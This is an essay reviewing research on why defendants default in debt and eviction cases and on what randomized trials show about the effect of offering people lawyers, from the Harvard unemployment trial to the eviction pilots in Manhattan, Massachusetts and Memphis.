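If people default because they don't understand the lawsuit or have lost track of it, a well-designed letter might help. Greiner and Matthews (2015), in *The Problem of Default, Part I*, tested this in debt cases in the Boston Municipal Court. They randomly assigned defendants to receive one of two mailings or none. Each mailing roughly doubled the rate at which defendants took part in their cases, and neither worked better than the other.

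In *Engaging Financially Distressed Consumers*, Greiner, Jimenez and Lupica describe self-help materials that include sticky notes for a calendar, blank lines for the date and place of the hearing, and a self-affirmation exercise. They expected defendants to need help with planning and confidence as well as with the law. But the two Boston mailings did equally well, so the details of a mailing may matter less than sending one at all.

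A letter that doubles a low response rate can still leave most defendants in default. If the rate rises from 10 to 20 of every 100 defendants, 80 still default. Those who respond benefit only if responding changes the outcome of their cases.

*From Policy to Practice* (Von Geldern, 2026) reports a trial in Pierce County, Washington, of a postcard sent to tenants about a week before their first eviction hearing. Low-income tenants in Washington have a right to counsel, but in practice most had to attend this hearing to get a lawyer. The postcard told them to attend and gave contact details for a local legal-aid group. To counter shame, it added "YOU DESERVE THE CHANCE TO DEFEND YOURSELF IN COURT."

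The trial covered 712 hearings scheduled between January and May 2025. Von Geldern randomly assigned 366 to get a postcard and 346 to get none. Tenants attended 60.3 percent of the hearings in the postcard group and 52.0 percent in the group without postcards, counting canceled hearings as not attended. The difference amounts to one more tenant in court for every 12 postcards.

The benefits after that were much less certain. The odds that the court appointed a lawyer were 29 percent higher in the postcard group, and the odds of an eviction judgment were 15 percent lower, but chance could explain either difference. The results for eviction judgments were consistent with anything from a 38 percent reduction in the odds to a 15 percent increase.

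The trial was probably too small to settle this. The postcard brought in about 8 more tenants per 100 hearings. Even if attending had saved all of them from eviction, judgments would have fallen by only about 8 percentage points, a change that a trial of this size could easily miss.

Von Geldern did find one clear difference in the 235 cases where the tenant had to pay money. The amounts were 16.7 percent, or about $1,887, lower in the postcard group. But this comparison leaves out tenants who avoided a money judgment, so it loses some of the protection that random assignment gives against existing differences between the groups. It was also one of several outcomes checked, and checking more outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance.

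In an Arizona trial, Bernal and Yuan gave tenants a link to a self-help website where they could look up their case, investigate defenses, sign up for text reminders and fill in an answer. Access to the website did not increase attendance or improve outcomes overall, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025). The materials also made Hispanic tenants more likely to face a writ for their removal and corporate landlords less likely to drop their cases.

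Bernal and Yuan suggest that the materials led some tenants to resist who would otherwise have paid or settled. Corporate landlords often file for eviction to collect rent and drop the case once the tenant pays. A tenant who files a weak defense may provoke the landlord into seeking removal instead. This explanation is tentative because it rests on a subgroup result, which is more likely to be a chance finding than a result for the full sample. But taking part without a lawyer could plausibly leave a tenant worse off in this way.

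Von Geldern thinks the Washington postcard worked better because it came with a realistic chance of a free lawyer, while the Arizona tenants would still have had to defend themselves. That seems right to me, but the postcard also served as a reminder and carried the logo of a group that some tenants already trusted. The trial could not separate these effects.

Clearer evidence that showing up helps comes from a different kind of court case. *Tripping through Hoops* (Emanuel and Ho, 2022) reports a field experiment that cut failures to appear by 39 percent, and uses the random assignment to estimate the effects of missing court. In lower-level cases, missing court raised the fines and fees people paid by 60 percent, or $80. It had no effect on later arrests. The $80 figure can't be applied to debt suits, where the harm is different because a defendant who stays home loses the chance to contest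 the claim.

A newer eviction trial, *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, may provide more evidence on what happens afterward. Its registered outcomes include legal representation, writs and time to resolution. If the researchers can link the records, they will also study tenants' credit and whether tenants moved.

### Whether absent defendants had a defense

Many people who default probably do owe the money. Pew's 2020 review cites an Arizona judge who thought some defendants give up because they can't afford to pay, and a collections lawyer who said others see no point in missing work for the hearing. Both were describing people who had not come to court, and the review calls the evidence on their reasons scant.

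Defaulting can also make financial sense for someone with a good defense. If the defense would take $300 off the debt, but answering would cost $200 in fees and $150 in lost pay, the defendant saves $50 by defaulting. Hiring a lawyer makes even less sense when the lawyer's bill would exceed the debt, which NCSC says is often the case. A court therefore can't infer from such a default whether the claim is correct.

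The Boston result suggests that knowing they will lose is not the only reason defendants stay away. The letters roughly doubled participation, even though a letter can't give anyone a defense. Some of the people who responded may only have wanted a payment plan, but they had not knowingly chosen to ignore the case. In Von Geldern's interviews with 23 Washington tenants who had faced eviction judgments, tenants described confusion about the required steps, trouble complying with them, and fear or shame.

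Simpler procedure alone does not solve the problem of default. Most Massachusetts debt cases are in small claims court, which states designed for people without lawyers, but more than half of the state's debt cases end in default.

Checking creditors' paperwork is a more direct way to test whether defendants have defenses. Since 2011, Connecticut has required fuller evidence in debt suits. Researchers randomly selected 88 suits that debt buyers filed there in 2021 and 2022, and found that none met all the documentation requirements. Most still ended in a default judgment, which the state's rules should have prevented. The missing documents gave all 88 defendants an objection to raise, though they do not prove that the defendants owed nothing.

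Every state limits how long a creditor has to sue over a debt, from three years in Mississippi to ten in Rhode Island, but the defendant usually has to raise the limit as a defense. A Mississippi borrower sued over a four-year-old debt would lose by saying nothing, even though pointing out the debt's age could defeat the claim. Pew reports that collectors sometimes win by default on expired debts and on claims with inaccurate information. Nobody knows how often, partly because a default leaves no record of the defenses the defendant could have used.

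Results for defendants with lawyers also suggest that many claims are open to challenge. In more than 165,000 Utah debt cases from 2015 to 2017, 53 percent of defendants with lawyers won, compared with 19 percent of those without. People with strong defenses have more reason to hire a lawyer, so absent defendants would probably not have won half their cases. But the Connecticut and Utah evidence is enough to reject the assumption that absent defendants have no defense.

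Courts could check the documents before entering a default. As one such check, New York City's courts already mail the defendant a separate notice of the lawsuit and refuse to enter a default if the post office returns it as undeliverable. In 2026, Virginia and Washington passed laws that require creditors to file proof of the debt and courts to confirm that the proof is accurate and authentic.

Similar laws elsewhere have had mixed results. Research in California, Connecticut and Minnesota suggests that courts may not examine the documents thoroughly even when the law requires it. In a small survey of California court staff by the Debt Collection Lab, a minority thought default judgments against consumers were a problem in their court. The Los Angeles Superior Court is now working with Stanford researchers on using AI to help staff review debt claims. In preliminary evaluations, reviewers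 with AI support made 53 percent fewer errors and took 33 percent less time than those without it.

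## Telling a lawyer's effect from the choice of who gets one

In the Utah debt cases, defendants with lawyers won nearly three times as often as defendants without them. Most research on legal representation relies on comparisons like this one, which can't show how much of the difference the lawyers caused. People who get lawyers often differ from people who don't in ways that would affect their results anyway, a problem researchers call selection.

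### How selection misleads

Suppose 200 tenants face eviction in one court. Half have strong cases and win 60 percent of the time. The other half have weak cases and win 20 percent of the time. A legal-aid office has room for 100 clients, and its lawyers make no difference to any case. The lawyers choose 80 tenants with strong cases and 20 with weak ones, and 52 of these clients win. Of the 100 tenants they turn away, 28 win. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a gap of 24 percentage points in win rates, all of it due to the lawyers' choice of clients.

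Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the lawyers now raise every client's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but take 80 weak cases and 20 strong ones because they think clients with weak cases need the most help. Their clients win 48 cases and the other tenants win 52, so the lawyers look slightly harmful even though they improved every client's chances.

Real lawyers choose clients in both ways. A lawyer who gets paid only for winning has good reason to prefer strong cases that take little work. Some free services also look for strong cases. *Do Lawyers Matter?* (Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski 2016), a review of research across nine areas of law, describes a volunteer-lawyer project for immigration appeals. From 2002 to 2011, immigrants challenging an unfavorable decision succeeded about 31 percent of the time with the project's help and 9.5 percent without a lawyer. An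 earlier official evaluation of the project credited representation for such gaps but also stated that the project picked "the most meritorious cases," a combination Greiner and Pattanayak called breathtaking.

In a study of public housing evictions in Hawaii, Karl Monsma and Richard Lempert found that lawyers tended to take the tougher cases, though they turned down those they considered hopeless.

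Clients also select themselves. To get free help, a tenant may have to realize that a lawyer would be useful, keep calling a busy phone line and explain the problem clearly. Someone who can do that may also be good at finding documents and persuading witnesses to come to court. But people may also search hardest for a lawyer when they expect to lose, or when losing would be a disaster.

In juvenile courts, judges can influence who gets a lawyer, which makes the lawyer's effect harder to isolate. In a Missouri study of young people facing felony charges, those with private lawyers were three times as likely to be removed from their homes as those without lawyers, and those with public defenders were five times as likely. The researchers adjusted these figures for the characteristics of each case.

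Greiner and Pattanayak doubt that the lawyers in such studies caused the worse outcomes. Under a 1967 Supreme Court decision, *In re Gault*, a child who may be confined must have a lawyer or knowingly give up the right to one. Some judges probably decided early which children they were likely to confine and appointed lawyers mainly for them. If so, these children got lawyers because they were already likely to be confined, and the lawyers did not cause their confinement.

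The usual remedy is regression, a statistical method that adjusts for differences between cases or people. It can adjust only for recorded differences, and court files rarely show how persistent or articulate a person is. Greiner and Pattanayak found that education, a possible substitute for those traits, had little predictive value in their data. They also had law students rate the strength of each case after an intake interview, but including the ratings did not change the results or make them more precise.

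Many studies also count only cases that reach a hearing. A lawyer may change which cases those are by settling a strong case early, persuading a client to drop a hopeless one, or getting a client who would otherwise have defaulted to appear in court. Regression can't correct for this, because the data leave out the cases that ended before a hearing.

### From an offer of help to the effect of a lawyer

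Assigning lawyers by lottery would solve the problem in the invented court. Each group would get roughly 50 strong cases and 50 weak ones, so if lawyers made no difference, the two groups would have similar results. But researchers can ethically randomize only the offer of a lawyer. They can't force people to accept it or stop those not offered one from finding help elsewhere.

The most reliable result of a trial that randomly offers people a lawyer is the offer effect, the difference in outcomes between people who were offered one and people who weren't. It counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who never took up the offer and people who found a lawyer without it.

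Many readers of Greiner and Pattanayak's drafts thought this was silly and urged the researchers, "with startling force," to compare the people who had lawyers with the people who did not. Greiner and Pattanayak refused to run that comparison because it would reintroduce selection into the trial. People who find a lawyer after one office turns them away are probably unusually determined. The offered group contains equally determined people, but researchers can't identify them because they didn't have to keep looking.

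Greiner and Pattanayak compare a legal-aid office to a football coach deciding whether to pass or run. The coach should count the yards gained on every play called as a pass, not just on completed passes. The office likewise controls only its offers, so it should count the results for everyone who receives one. If only 3 percent of people accept, the office has a problem even if those few clients do very well. It also has a problem if 98 percent of the people it turns away find a lawyer elsewhere.

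Still, a tenant deciding whether to hire a lawyer wants to know what having one would do. The use effect is the estimated effect of having a lawyer, for people whose representation depended on the offer. The standard way to calculate it is:

Use effect = (win rate of the offered group − win rate of the other group) ÷ (share of the offered group with a lawyer − share of the other group with a lawyer)

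Suppose 50 percent of the offered group win, compared with 40 percent of the others, for an offer effect of 10 percentage points. Suppose 80 percent of the offered group have lawyers, compared with 30 percent of the others. The offer then gave lawyers to 50 more people in every 100. If it did not change anyone else's outcome, those 50 people account for all 10 extra wins. Dividing 10 by 50 gives a use effect of 20 percentage points.

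This calculation assumes that the offer is random and doesn't discourage anyone from getting a lawyer they would otherwise have had. The offer also has to change whether a fair number of people have a lawyer, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance differences. Finally, one person's offer must not affect another person's case, as it could if the lawyers' new clients slowed down the whole court.

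The assumption most likely to fail is that the offer affects results only by changing whether someone has a lawyer. A tenant might learn about a good defense during the intake call, never hire the lawyer, and win with that defense. Another might accept a novice through the offer when she would otherwise have found an experienced lawyer. In both cases, any resulting change in outcome is wrongly counted in the formula as an effect of having a lawyer rather than not having one.

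Even if every assumption holds, the estimated effect of using a lawyer doesn't cover people who would have found one anyway or would never have accepted one.

### The Harvard unemployment trial

Greiner and Pattanayak ran their trial with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student law office supervised by faculty, which represented people in the Boston area seeking unemployment benefits. In Massachusetts, a state official first grants or refuses the claim. The losing side, either the claimant or the former employer, can then appeal to an administrative law judge, who hears the case from the beginning. Employers have a reason to contest claims because successful ones can raise their unemployment taxes.

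Between 2008 and 2010, the trial enrolled 207 eligible people who had phoned the bureau for help. The researchers randomly selected 78 to be offered representation. The other 129 got the names and phone numbers of other free services. The chance of an offer varied from 15 to 75 percent over the year because students wanted more cases at the start of a semester. The researchers weighted the results to correct for this.

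| Result | Offered help | Not offered help |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 78 | 129 |
| Had a representative from any source | More than 90% | About 39% |
| Won | 76% | 72% |
| Won, where the state had first refused benefits | 70% | 65% |
| Average days from intake interview to decision | 53.1 | 37.3 |

The difference in win rates was 4.7 percentage points before rounding. If the offer had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about half the time. The 95 percent interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from −6 to +16 points. A statistical model that used background information about the claimants narrowed it to between −6 and +9 points.

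The trial could fairly easily have missed a useful benefit. In simulations where the offer truly raised the win rate by 10 points, about one simulated trial in five still showed a gap no bigger than the one in the actual trial. Greiner and Pattanayak interpret this as odds of four to one against a gain that large. That goes too far, because the simulations show how often a 10-point gain would produce such a small gap, not how likely a 10-point gain is. Their conclusion that a very large effect is unlikely is better supported.

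The evidence of delay was much clearer. Cases took about 40 percent longer when the bureau offered help (interval 20 to 70 percent). The offer added 12 to 16 days, depending on the method, probably because students needed time to investigate and prepare.

Delay matters to someone who has just lost a job. The state had wrongly refused benefits to roughly a third of the bureau's clients, who would eventually win and receive back payments but had to manage without the money until then. Greiner and Pattanayak concluded that, in purely financial terms, claimants might have been better off without the offer.

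That conclusion depends heavily on the true effect on winning being close to zero. If a win is worth 20 weeks of benefits, raising the chance of winning by 5 percentage points is worth one week of benefits on average. The delay postpones payments but doesn't reduce them, so even a small increase in the chance of winning could be worth a two-week wait for many claimants.

### What the comparison group's lawyers did to the result

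About 39 percent of the people the bureau turned away found help elsewhere. The share could have been as high as 60 percent, because the records did not show whether people who withdrew had a representative. The trial therefore compared a group in which nearly everyone had help with one in which about two in five people did, rather than with one in which nobody had a lawyer.

This makes the use effect very uncertain. If 90 percent of the offered group and 39 percent of the others had help, the formula gives an effect of about 9 points from the 4.7-point gap. If 60 percent of the others had help instead, it gives about 16 points. Greiner and Pattanayak used a more elaborate model and got an interval from −14 to +23 points, which they called "so wide as to be useless."

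Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski summarize the replies from other scholars. Andrew Martin questioned whether a trial this small, with so many winners in both groups, could have detected an effect. Theodore Eisenberg thought the evidence was inconclusive but still supported a positive effect of the offer. David Udell pointed out that the lawyers who helped the comparison group may have had more experience than the Harvard students. Udell also wanted the article's summary to state the share of that group who had found help, which he put at 49 percent.

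Martin's objection is persuasive because 72 percent of the comparison group already won, which left limited room for improvement. Eisenberg is right that the estimate was positive, but a gap that chance would produce half the time is very weak evidence of a benefit. Udell's point about experience matters most for the use effect. It matters less for judging whether the bureau's offers improved on the help already available in Boston, because that help included the other lawyers.

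Greiner and Pattanayak responded to the concern about the comparison group by arguing that, because the trial had detected the delay, the difference in representation was big enough to reveal a large effect on winning too. But the delay was itself a large effect, so detecting it does not show that the trial could have detected a gain of 5 or 10 percentage points in the win rate.

### Three explanations for the small difference

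Greiner and Pattanayak suspected that the bureau was mostly reaching people who did not need its help. Claimants had to phone the office themselves, which may have favored organized and persistent people. Among claimants appealing a refusal, 65 percent of the comparison group won, compared with 47 percent across Massachusetts. When the employer appealed, 83 percent of the comparison group won, compared with 75 percent statewide.

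The comparison is rough because the statewide figures include other offices and other kinds of dispute. Two-fifths of the comparison group had representatives, who could explain part of its high win rate if they were effective. The researchers do not address this possibility, which would make the same numbers evidence that representation helps.

Their second explanation is that people could manage the hearings without a lawyer. A state official had already collected documents, and the judge questioned every witness first. Some judges may also have made a special effort to help people without representatives. Eviction courts largely leave the parties to collect documents and question witnesses themselves, so a small effect in the Boston hearings would not imply a small effect in eviction courts.

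The third explanation is that the disputes were fairly simple. Typical questions were whether an employer had a good reason to fire someone or a worker had a good reason to quit. The bureau's cases rarely needed expert witnesses.

The researchers rejected the idea that the students were bad at the job. One hearing officer told them, "The Harvard kids know their cases." One of the 78 cases also led the state to change a rule about benefits for people who lose part-time jobs. Comparing win rates misses gains like this for people outside the study.

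### Whether the other studies are worth anything

After this result, Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed the dozens of earlier studies that had reported large benefits from lawyers. They fully trusted only two from the United States, one on juvenile courts and one on New York City's Housing Court, both of which had randomized the offer of a lawyer. They considered nearly all the rest untrustworthy, though not necessarily wrong. About half of the studies reported at least one result without any measure of statistical uncertainty. Greiner and Pattanayak were also skeptical of Rebecca Sandefur's attempt to combine the better studies into a range of possible effects.

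One of Greiner and Pattanayak's main examples was a 2006 study of the same Massachusetts unemployment appeals. It found that claimants with representatives were 19 to 24 percentage points more likely to win, while the trial found no clear effect. They use the contrast to warn that selection can produce differences of that size.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. The 2006 study compared people who had representatives with people who did not, whereas the trial's main result measures the effect of being offered one. The trial's interval for the effect of having a representative extends to 23 points, so most of the earlier study's range is still possible. The trial therefore does not prove the 2006 study wrong, though it may well be, since it adjusted for nothing and counted only people who reached a hearing.

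Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski reviewed much of the same research and concluded that lawyers do matter. People with lawyers got better results in studies of housing, employment, family, small claims, tax, bankruptcy and injury cases. The evidence on government benefits was less clear, and juvenile court was the main exception. Outside juvenile court, they noted jokingly, studies that found no benefit tended to involve a legal-aid clinic at Harvard.

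They accept that selection affects many of these studies, and that it might be the best explanation in family and injury cases. But they doubt it explains the whole pattern. In small claims cases, for example, so little money is at stake that it is not obvious why people with better cases would be the ones to get lawyers.

Some research also shows how lawyers might be helping. In nearly all the studies where researchers observed lawyers at work, the lawyers raised more arguments and asked more questions than people without lawyers did. In one bankruptcy study, courts more often dismissed the cases of people without lawyers for failing to file required information. A lawyer could easily prevent that mistake, but a more organized client might avoid it even without one.

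Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski are right only if no single bias makes people with lawyers look more successful almost everywhere. At least two biases could plausibly do this. Persistent people are more likely to find lawyers and probably more likely to win most kinds of case, and many lawyers prefer cases they expect to win. If either bias is strong enough, 50 studies that share it provide little more evidence of a lawyer's effect than one study would.

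Greiner and Pattanayak argue that nobody can tell in advance whether selection exaggerates or hides the effect of lawyers. But if it exaggerated the effect in some areas of law and hid it in others, it would be surprising for nearly all the results to favor lawyers unless lawyers really helped. They can dismiss the overall pattern, as well as the number in each study, only if selection is strong and favors people with lawyers in most areas.

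Research on juvenile courts, which has used both methods, gives some support to their skepticism. Seven studies based on court files suggested that lawyers led to harsher outcomes. The randomized study covered two cities. In one, courts found 40 percent of the children offered lawyers delinquent, compared with 56 percent of the others. In the other, the offer had no discernible effect. The comparison is imperfect because a finding of delinquency is different from a sentence. Still, the trial found no sign of the harm that the court-file studies suggested, even though several of them had adjusted for the seriousness of the offense.

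Lawyers probably help in most of the areas reviewed, but court files appear to be a poor guide to how much. That may be enough to defend the legal profession, but a legal-aid office deciding whether its next 100 clients should be tenants or unemployed workers needs to know the size of the effect. Greiner and Pattanayak had this kind of decision in mind, and expected that there would never be enough money to give every poor person a lawyer. In *Beyond Gideon* (2026), an episode of the podcast Proof Over Precedent, Greiner joined a law professor and a federal judge to discuss the shortcomings of the campaign for a civil right to counsel and possible alternatives.

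If lawyers are scarce, it matters whether they can recognize the cases in which they would change the result. Some legal-aid lawyers objected to randomized trials because a lottery prevents them from using that skill. Greiner and Pattanayak proposed using two lotteries to test whether lawyers have it. The first would decide whether lawyers chose whom to help in a group of people or a second lottery selected them at random. If lawyers can recognize the cases where they would change the result, the group in which they chose should win more often overall, counting the people they turned away.

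## Randomized trials of lawyers in eviction cases

Researchers have run four main trials that randomly offered tenants a free lawyer, with differing results. In Manhattan and in one Massachusetts court, tenants who got the offer did much better than those who did not. In another Massachusetts court, the offer made no detectable difference. In Memphis, it made a large difference for ten months and then very little. California also ran a trial in 2015, but Caspi and Rafkin describe its results as mixed and hard to interpret, and have concerns about its validity.

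In Manhattan and Memphis, researchers compared tenants who were offered a lawyer with tenants who were not offered one and got almost no legal help. In Massachusetts, all the tenants got some legal help, and researchers tested how much full representation added to it.

### Volunteer lawyers in Manhattan

Between September 1993 and June 1994, a paralegal at Manhattan's Housing Court approached tenants who were in line at the clerk's office to respond to their landlords' lawsuits for unpaid rent. Tenants who were poor, had no lawyer and wanted one met a lawyer from the Legal Aid Society, who checked that they faced eviction and could benefit from representation. An assistant then handed the lawyer a sealed envelope. Depending on the card inside, the tenant either got help or went back to the same place in line.

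Seron and colleagues compared 134 tenants who were offered a lawyer with 134 who were not. The court entered a judgment against 32 percent of the tenants offered a lawyer and 52 percent of the others. Sixteen percent of those offered a lawyer defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 28 percent of the others. Tenants offered a lawyer also got more agreements that required repairs or a rent reduction. Chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap in judgments, but with groups this small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 32 percentage points.

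Most of the lawyers were volunteers from corporate firms who had no housing court experience and took only one or two of these cases. Legal Aid staff worked closely with them on everything from strategy to trial, so tenants still benefited from specialists' experience.

In the offered group, 56 percent of tenants had a lawyer, compared with 4 percent of the others. The project had planned to give full representation only to tenants who seemed to need it, and advice or a paralegal's help to the rest. Staff abandoned the plan because they found they could not tell which cases needed a lawyer, which is evidence against the idea that legal-aid offices can identify the cases where they would change the result. But the project did not consistently provide lawyers to tenants whom staff had already assigned to advice or a paralegal.

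The offer therefore gave a lawyer to about 52 more tenants in every 100 and prevented 20 judgments. Dividing 20 by 52 gives a reduction of about 38 percentage points in the judgment rate among tenants who got a lawyer because of the offer. This may slightly overstate the lawyers' effect, because it includes any benefit from the paralegals and the advice.

Cases took longer when tenants were offered a lawyer, about 111 days compared with 82. But fewer of these cases had motions after the judgment, for example to delay an eviction or undo a harsh agreement (13 percent, compared with 29 percent in the other group). Seron and colleagues take this as a sign that the lawyers negotiated agreements that lasted.

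The judges may have narrowed the gap between the groups, because the court sent every case in the study to the same three judges, who had a reputation for fairness and for helping people without lawyers. Other features of the study probably widened the gap. All the tenants had already come to court, a lawyer had screened their cases, and Manhattan's extensive rent regulation gives lawyers many possible arguments. The court records don't show what happened afterward, including whether tenants kept their homes and whether landlords made the repairs they had promised.

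### The figures people usually quote

Advocates more often quote a different pair of numbers from the study's abstract. The court entered judgments against 22 percent of tenants with lawyers and 51 percent of tenants without them. These figures are almost certainly not the result of the random assignment, although they appear to be.

The quoted figures of 22 and 51 percent compare all tenants who had a lawyer with all who did not, regardless of the group they were randomly assigned to. Across both groups, 80 tenants had a lawyer and 188 did not, so those rates imply about 113 judgments. The randomized figures, 32 and 52 percent for two groups of 134 tenants, also give about 113. If the 22 and 51 percent had described the randomized groups, there would have been only about 98 judgments.

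This reintroduces selection bias, because staff had influenced who got a lawyer. The 29-point gap between the quoted figures is smaller than the 38-point effect of using a lawyer, so the quoted comparison seems to understate what lawyers did. This is probably because the 188 tenants without lawyers included 59 from the offered group, many of whom staff had not given lawyers because their cases seemed easier. The original guidelines reserved lesser help for tenants who, for example, had most of the rent or were articulate enough to negotiate for themselves. Some of these tenants would have avoided a judgment anyway.

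### Full representation and limited help in Massachusetts

Seron and colleagues wanted to test whether cheaper help could replace a lawyer, but couldn't because their sorting plan failed. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, studied a version of that question in Massachusetts. A Boston Bar Association task force wanted to show what a right to counsel could achieve in eviction cases, and found funding for two pilots. The researchers evaluated both without pay, on condition that they could publish the results.

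One pilot took place in a District Court, which hears many kinds of cases. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy published that trial of 129 households separately in 2013. About two-thirds of the households offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those that got only limited help, mainly with filling out court forms.

The other pilot mostly involved cases in the Northeast Housing Court, a specialist court north of Boston. People facing eviction phoned a legal-aid office and then had to attend either a class on eviction procedure or a meeting with a lawyer. If their landlord had already sued, they got help completing an answer and a request for the landlord's evidence, which automatically postponed the trial by two weeks. The researchers then randomly chose 85 people to be offered full representation. The other 99 were told about a program that provided a lawyer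 for the day of the hearing.

The same-day lawyer typically spent 10 to 25 minutes with a client in the hallway, then helped with negotiation and mediation. In this trial, the lawyer could not file motions or speak before the judge. Legal-aid lawyers spent an average of 12.4 hours on each case in the full-representation group and an estimated 1.7 hours in the other group.

Despite those extra hours, Greiner and colleagues found no clear difference in who kept the home, what the dispute cost the tenant or how much of the court's time it took. Most of the averages were close. The researchers wrote in the article that they had expected full representation to produce better results on possession and money, which makes it hard to attribute the findings to their own bias.

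About half of the people in the trial had called before the landlord sued, so the researchers could also check whether an early offer of a lawyer kept disputes out of court. They saw no very large effect, but there were only 102 such cases, and the landlord eventually sued in 55 of them.

For a legal-aid office, the hours matter as much as the result. The time spent on one fully represented case would have covered about seven cases at the other group's average. If the outcomes really are the same, the office should use that time to help seven clients instead of fully representing one.

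Neither Massachusetts trial included a group of tenants who got no help, so the Housing Court result could mean either that limited help worked as well as full representation or that neither helped tenants.

### Why the two Massachusetts courts differed

The Housing Court trial was small, but its size does not explain why the two trials had different results. If half of each group had kept their homes, chance alone could easily have produced a gap of up to about 14 percentage points in either direction. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit of 10 points, but it was unlikely to miss one of 30 points, like the one in the District Court.

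A simpler explanation is that the comparison groups got different amounts of help. Comparison tenants in the District Court trial had help with forms but mostly negotiated alone. Those in the Housing Court trial could bring a same-day lawyer to the negotiation, where nearly every case ended, and about 56 percent of those whose cases reached court did. This probably explains part of the difference, but same-day lawyers would have to be remarkably effective to explain all of it, because nearly half of the comparison group went to court without one.

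The Housing Court may have done some of a lawyer's work. Almost no case reached the judge until the parties had met with a Housing Specialist, a court employee whose work Greiner and colleagues called "mediation," in quotation marks. The specialist explained the law, looked into the facts, suggested terms and predicted how the judge would rule. If the parties still disagreed, the judge pressed them to settle. Of the 137 cases that went to court, only seven had a hearing with evidence, and only one ended in a judgment against a defendant who never showed up.

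A tenant has less need of a lawyer to point out that the landlord's claim is weak if a court employee has already said so. But the same system could also have kept lawyers from being useful, by steering every case toward a settlement before they could cause the landlord any trouble. Greiner and colleagues compare this second possibility to the juvenile-court trial, which had different results in two cities. In the city where lawyers made no difference, hearings were informal and centered on the judge, who could discourage lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

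The lawyers' tactics also differed. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, the Housing Court lawyers spent their extra hours on research, client meetings, requests for housing inspections and talks with the landlord's lawyer. They avoided delaying motions and jury requests. The District Court lawyers were more willing to use these tactics, which slow the case and cost the landlord money even when the tenant would eventually lose. The prospect of months without rent gives a landlord more reason to compromise.

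Intake may matter too. The Housing Court office relied on word of mouth and its website, so its clients were people who had found the number, called early and kept an appointment. Such people may cope unusually well without a lawyer, as Greiner and Pattanayak also suspected in the Harvard unemployment trial. The task force had wanted full representation to go to certain hard cases, such as those involving a disability or an alleged crime, but the lawyers did not screen strictly for them. The District Court office did more to seek out tenants and to choose cases where it expected a lawyer to make a difference.

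Landlords in the Housing Court trial were also much less likely to have a lawyer than landlords in Memphis or New York City. Records showed that the landlord had a lawyer in only 57 percent of the cases already in court when the tenant called. The researchers guess that the true figure was as high as 63 percent.

Two trials are too few to show how much each difference contributed. Offices that want to use the findings would benefit from comparing their own court with the two studied. Full representation may add little where a court employee already explains the law and a same-day lawyer is available, but a lot where tenants have only a form to guide them.

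### Memphis before and after the rent money ran out

Memphis is a much harder place to defend a tenant. In Tennessee, a landlord can start an eviction over any amount of unpaid rent. A tenant who withholds rent because of disrepair can use the disrepair as a defense only if they first told the landlord about it. Unlike New York, Massachusetts and California, Tennessee does not presume that an eviction is retaliation if it comes within six months of an action such as a complaint to a housing inspector.

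The lawyers, sixteen over two years, worked for The Works, a local housing nonprofit, according to *Right to Counsel A Memphis Pilot Program Report* (2025). Two were full-time staff. Nearly all the others worked alone or at small or mid-sized firms, and did not specialize in eviction defense. The nonprofit paid outside lawyers $325 a case.

Caspi and Rafkin's trial is by far the largest of the four and has the cleanest comparison between a lawyer and no lawyer. They randomly selected 307 tenants to be offered a lawyer and compared them with 833 who got only an email with general information about their rights. The tenants had applied online after their landlords filed for eviction. They typically earned about $1,300 a month, paid more than $900 in rent and owed about $2,000.

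Over the whole trial, 61 percent of the comparison group had an eviction judgment against them within 180 days of the landlord's filing. The offer of a lawyer reduced this by 13.9 percentage points. The offer raised the share of tenants with one of the program's lawyers by 61 points, so the effect of having one was larger, a reduction of 22.5 points. Having a lawyer also cut the average amount that courts ordered tenants to pay in judgments by $1,196, from $2,311, and raised the share of cases that the landlord dropped or settled by 17 points.

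Experience seemed to help a little. The two staff lawyers, who defended tenants all the time, postponed more hearings than the outside lawyers. Their clients also had fewer judgments, but chance could explain that difference. This is weak evidence about whether experience helps, because the program assigned lawyers mostly by availability rather than by lottery, and the experienced group had only two people.

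A more important change came halfway through the trial, at the end of 2022, when Memphis's $100 million pandemic emergency fund stopped paying tenants' rent. The fund had paid overdue rent and often a month or two of future rent. The average payment in the study was about $4,000, according to Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026). While the fund was paying, a lawyer could speed up the application and offer the landlord quick payment in return for dropping the case.

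| Period | Judgments in the comparison group | Use effect at 180 days | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2022, fund open | 57% | 37 points fewer | 23 to 51 fewer |
| From January 2023, fund closed | About 73% | 8 points fewer | 21 fewer to 6 more |

The difference of about 29 points between the two periods is too large to dismiss as chance. But the second estimate is still consistent with a substantial reduction, of about 21 points, so it does not show that lawyers have no effect without rental assistance.

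After the fund closed, lawyers still delayed judgments. They reduced judgments within the first 30 days by 18.6 percentage points, and Caspi and Rafkin estimate that having a lawyer gave tenants about three more weeks at home. Courts still entered most of the delayed judgments later.

Caspi and Rafkin have since revised their numbers slightly. In the 2026 podcast, they put judgments in the first period at 63 percent for tenants without the offer and 20 percent for those with a lawyer. They put the effect of the offer at 24 percentage points, up from about 21. They said the two groups in the second period were indistinguishable at 180 days. The revisions slightly sharpen the contrast but do not change the conclusion.

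### What a lawyer can change in a negotiation

Caspi and Rafkin use a bargaining model to explain why money might matter so much. Each side has an outside option, meaning what it can expect if talks fail. They settle if some deal would leave both better off than their outside options. Bargaining power then determines how they share the gain.

Suppose a landlord expects to be $1,500 better off by evicting a tenant than by dropping the case for nothing. If the tenant can raise only $1,000, no deal is possible, no matter how well anyone negotiates. If the tenant can raise $2,500 and would pay that much to stay, any payment between $1,500 and $2,500 suits both sides. A good lawyer might save the tenant $800 by getting the landlord to take $1,600 instead of $2,400, but the case settles either way.

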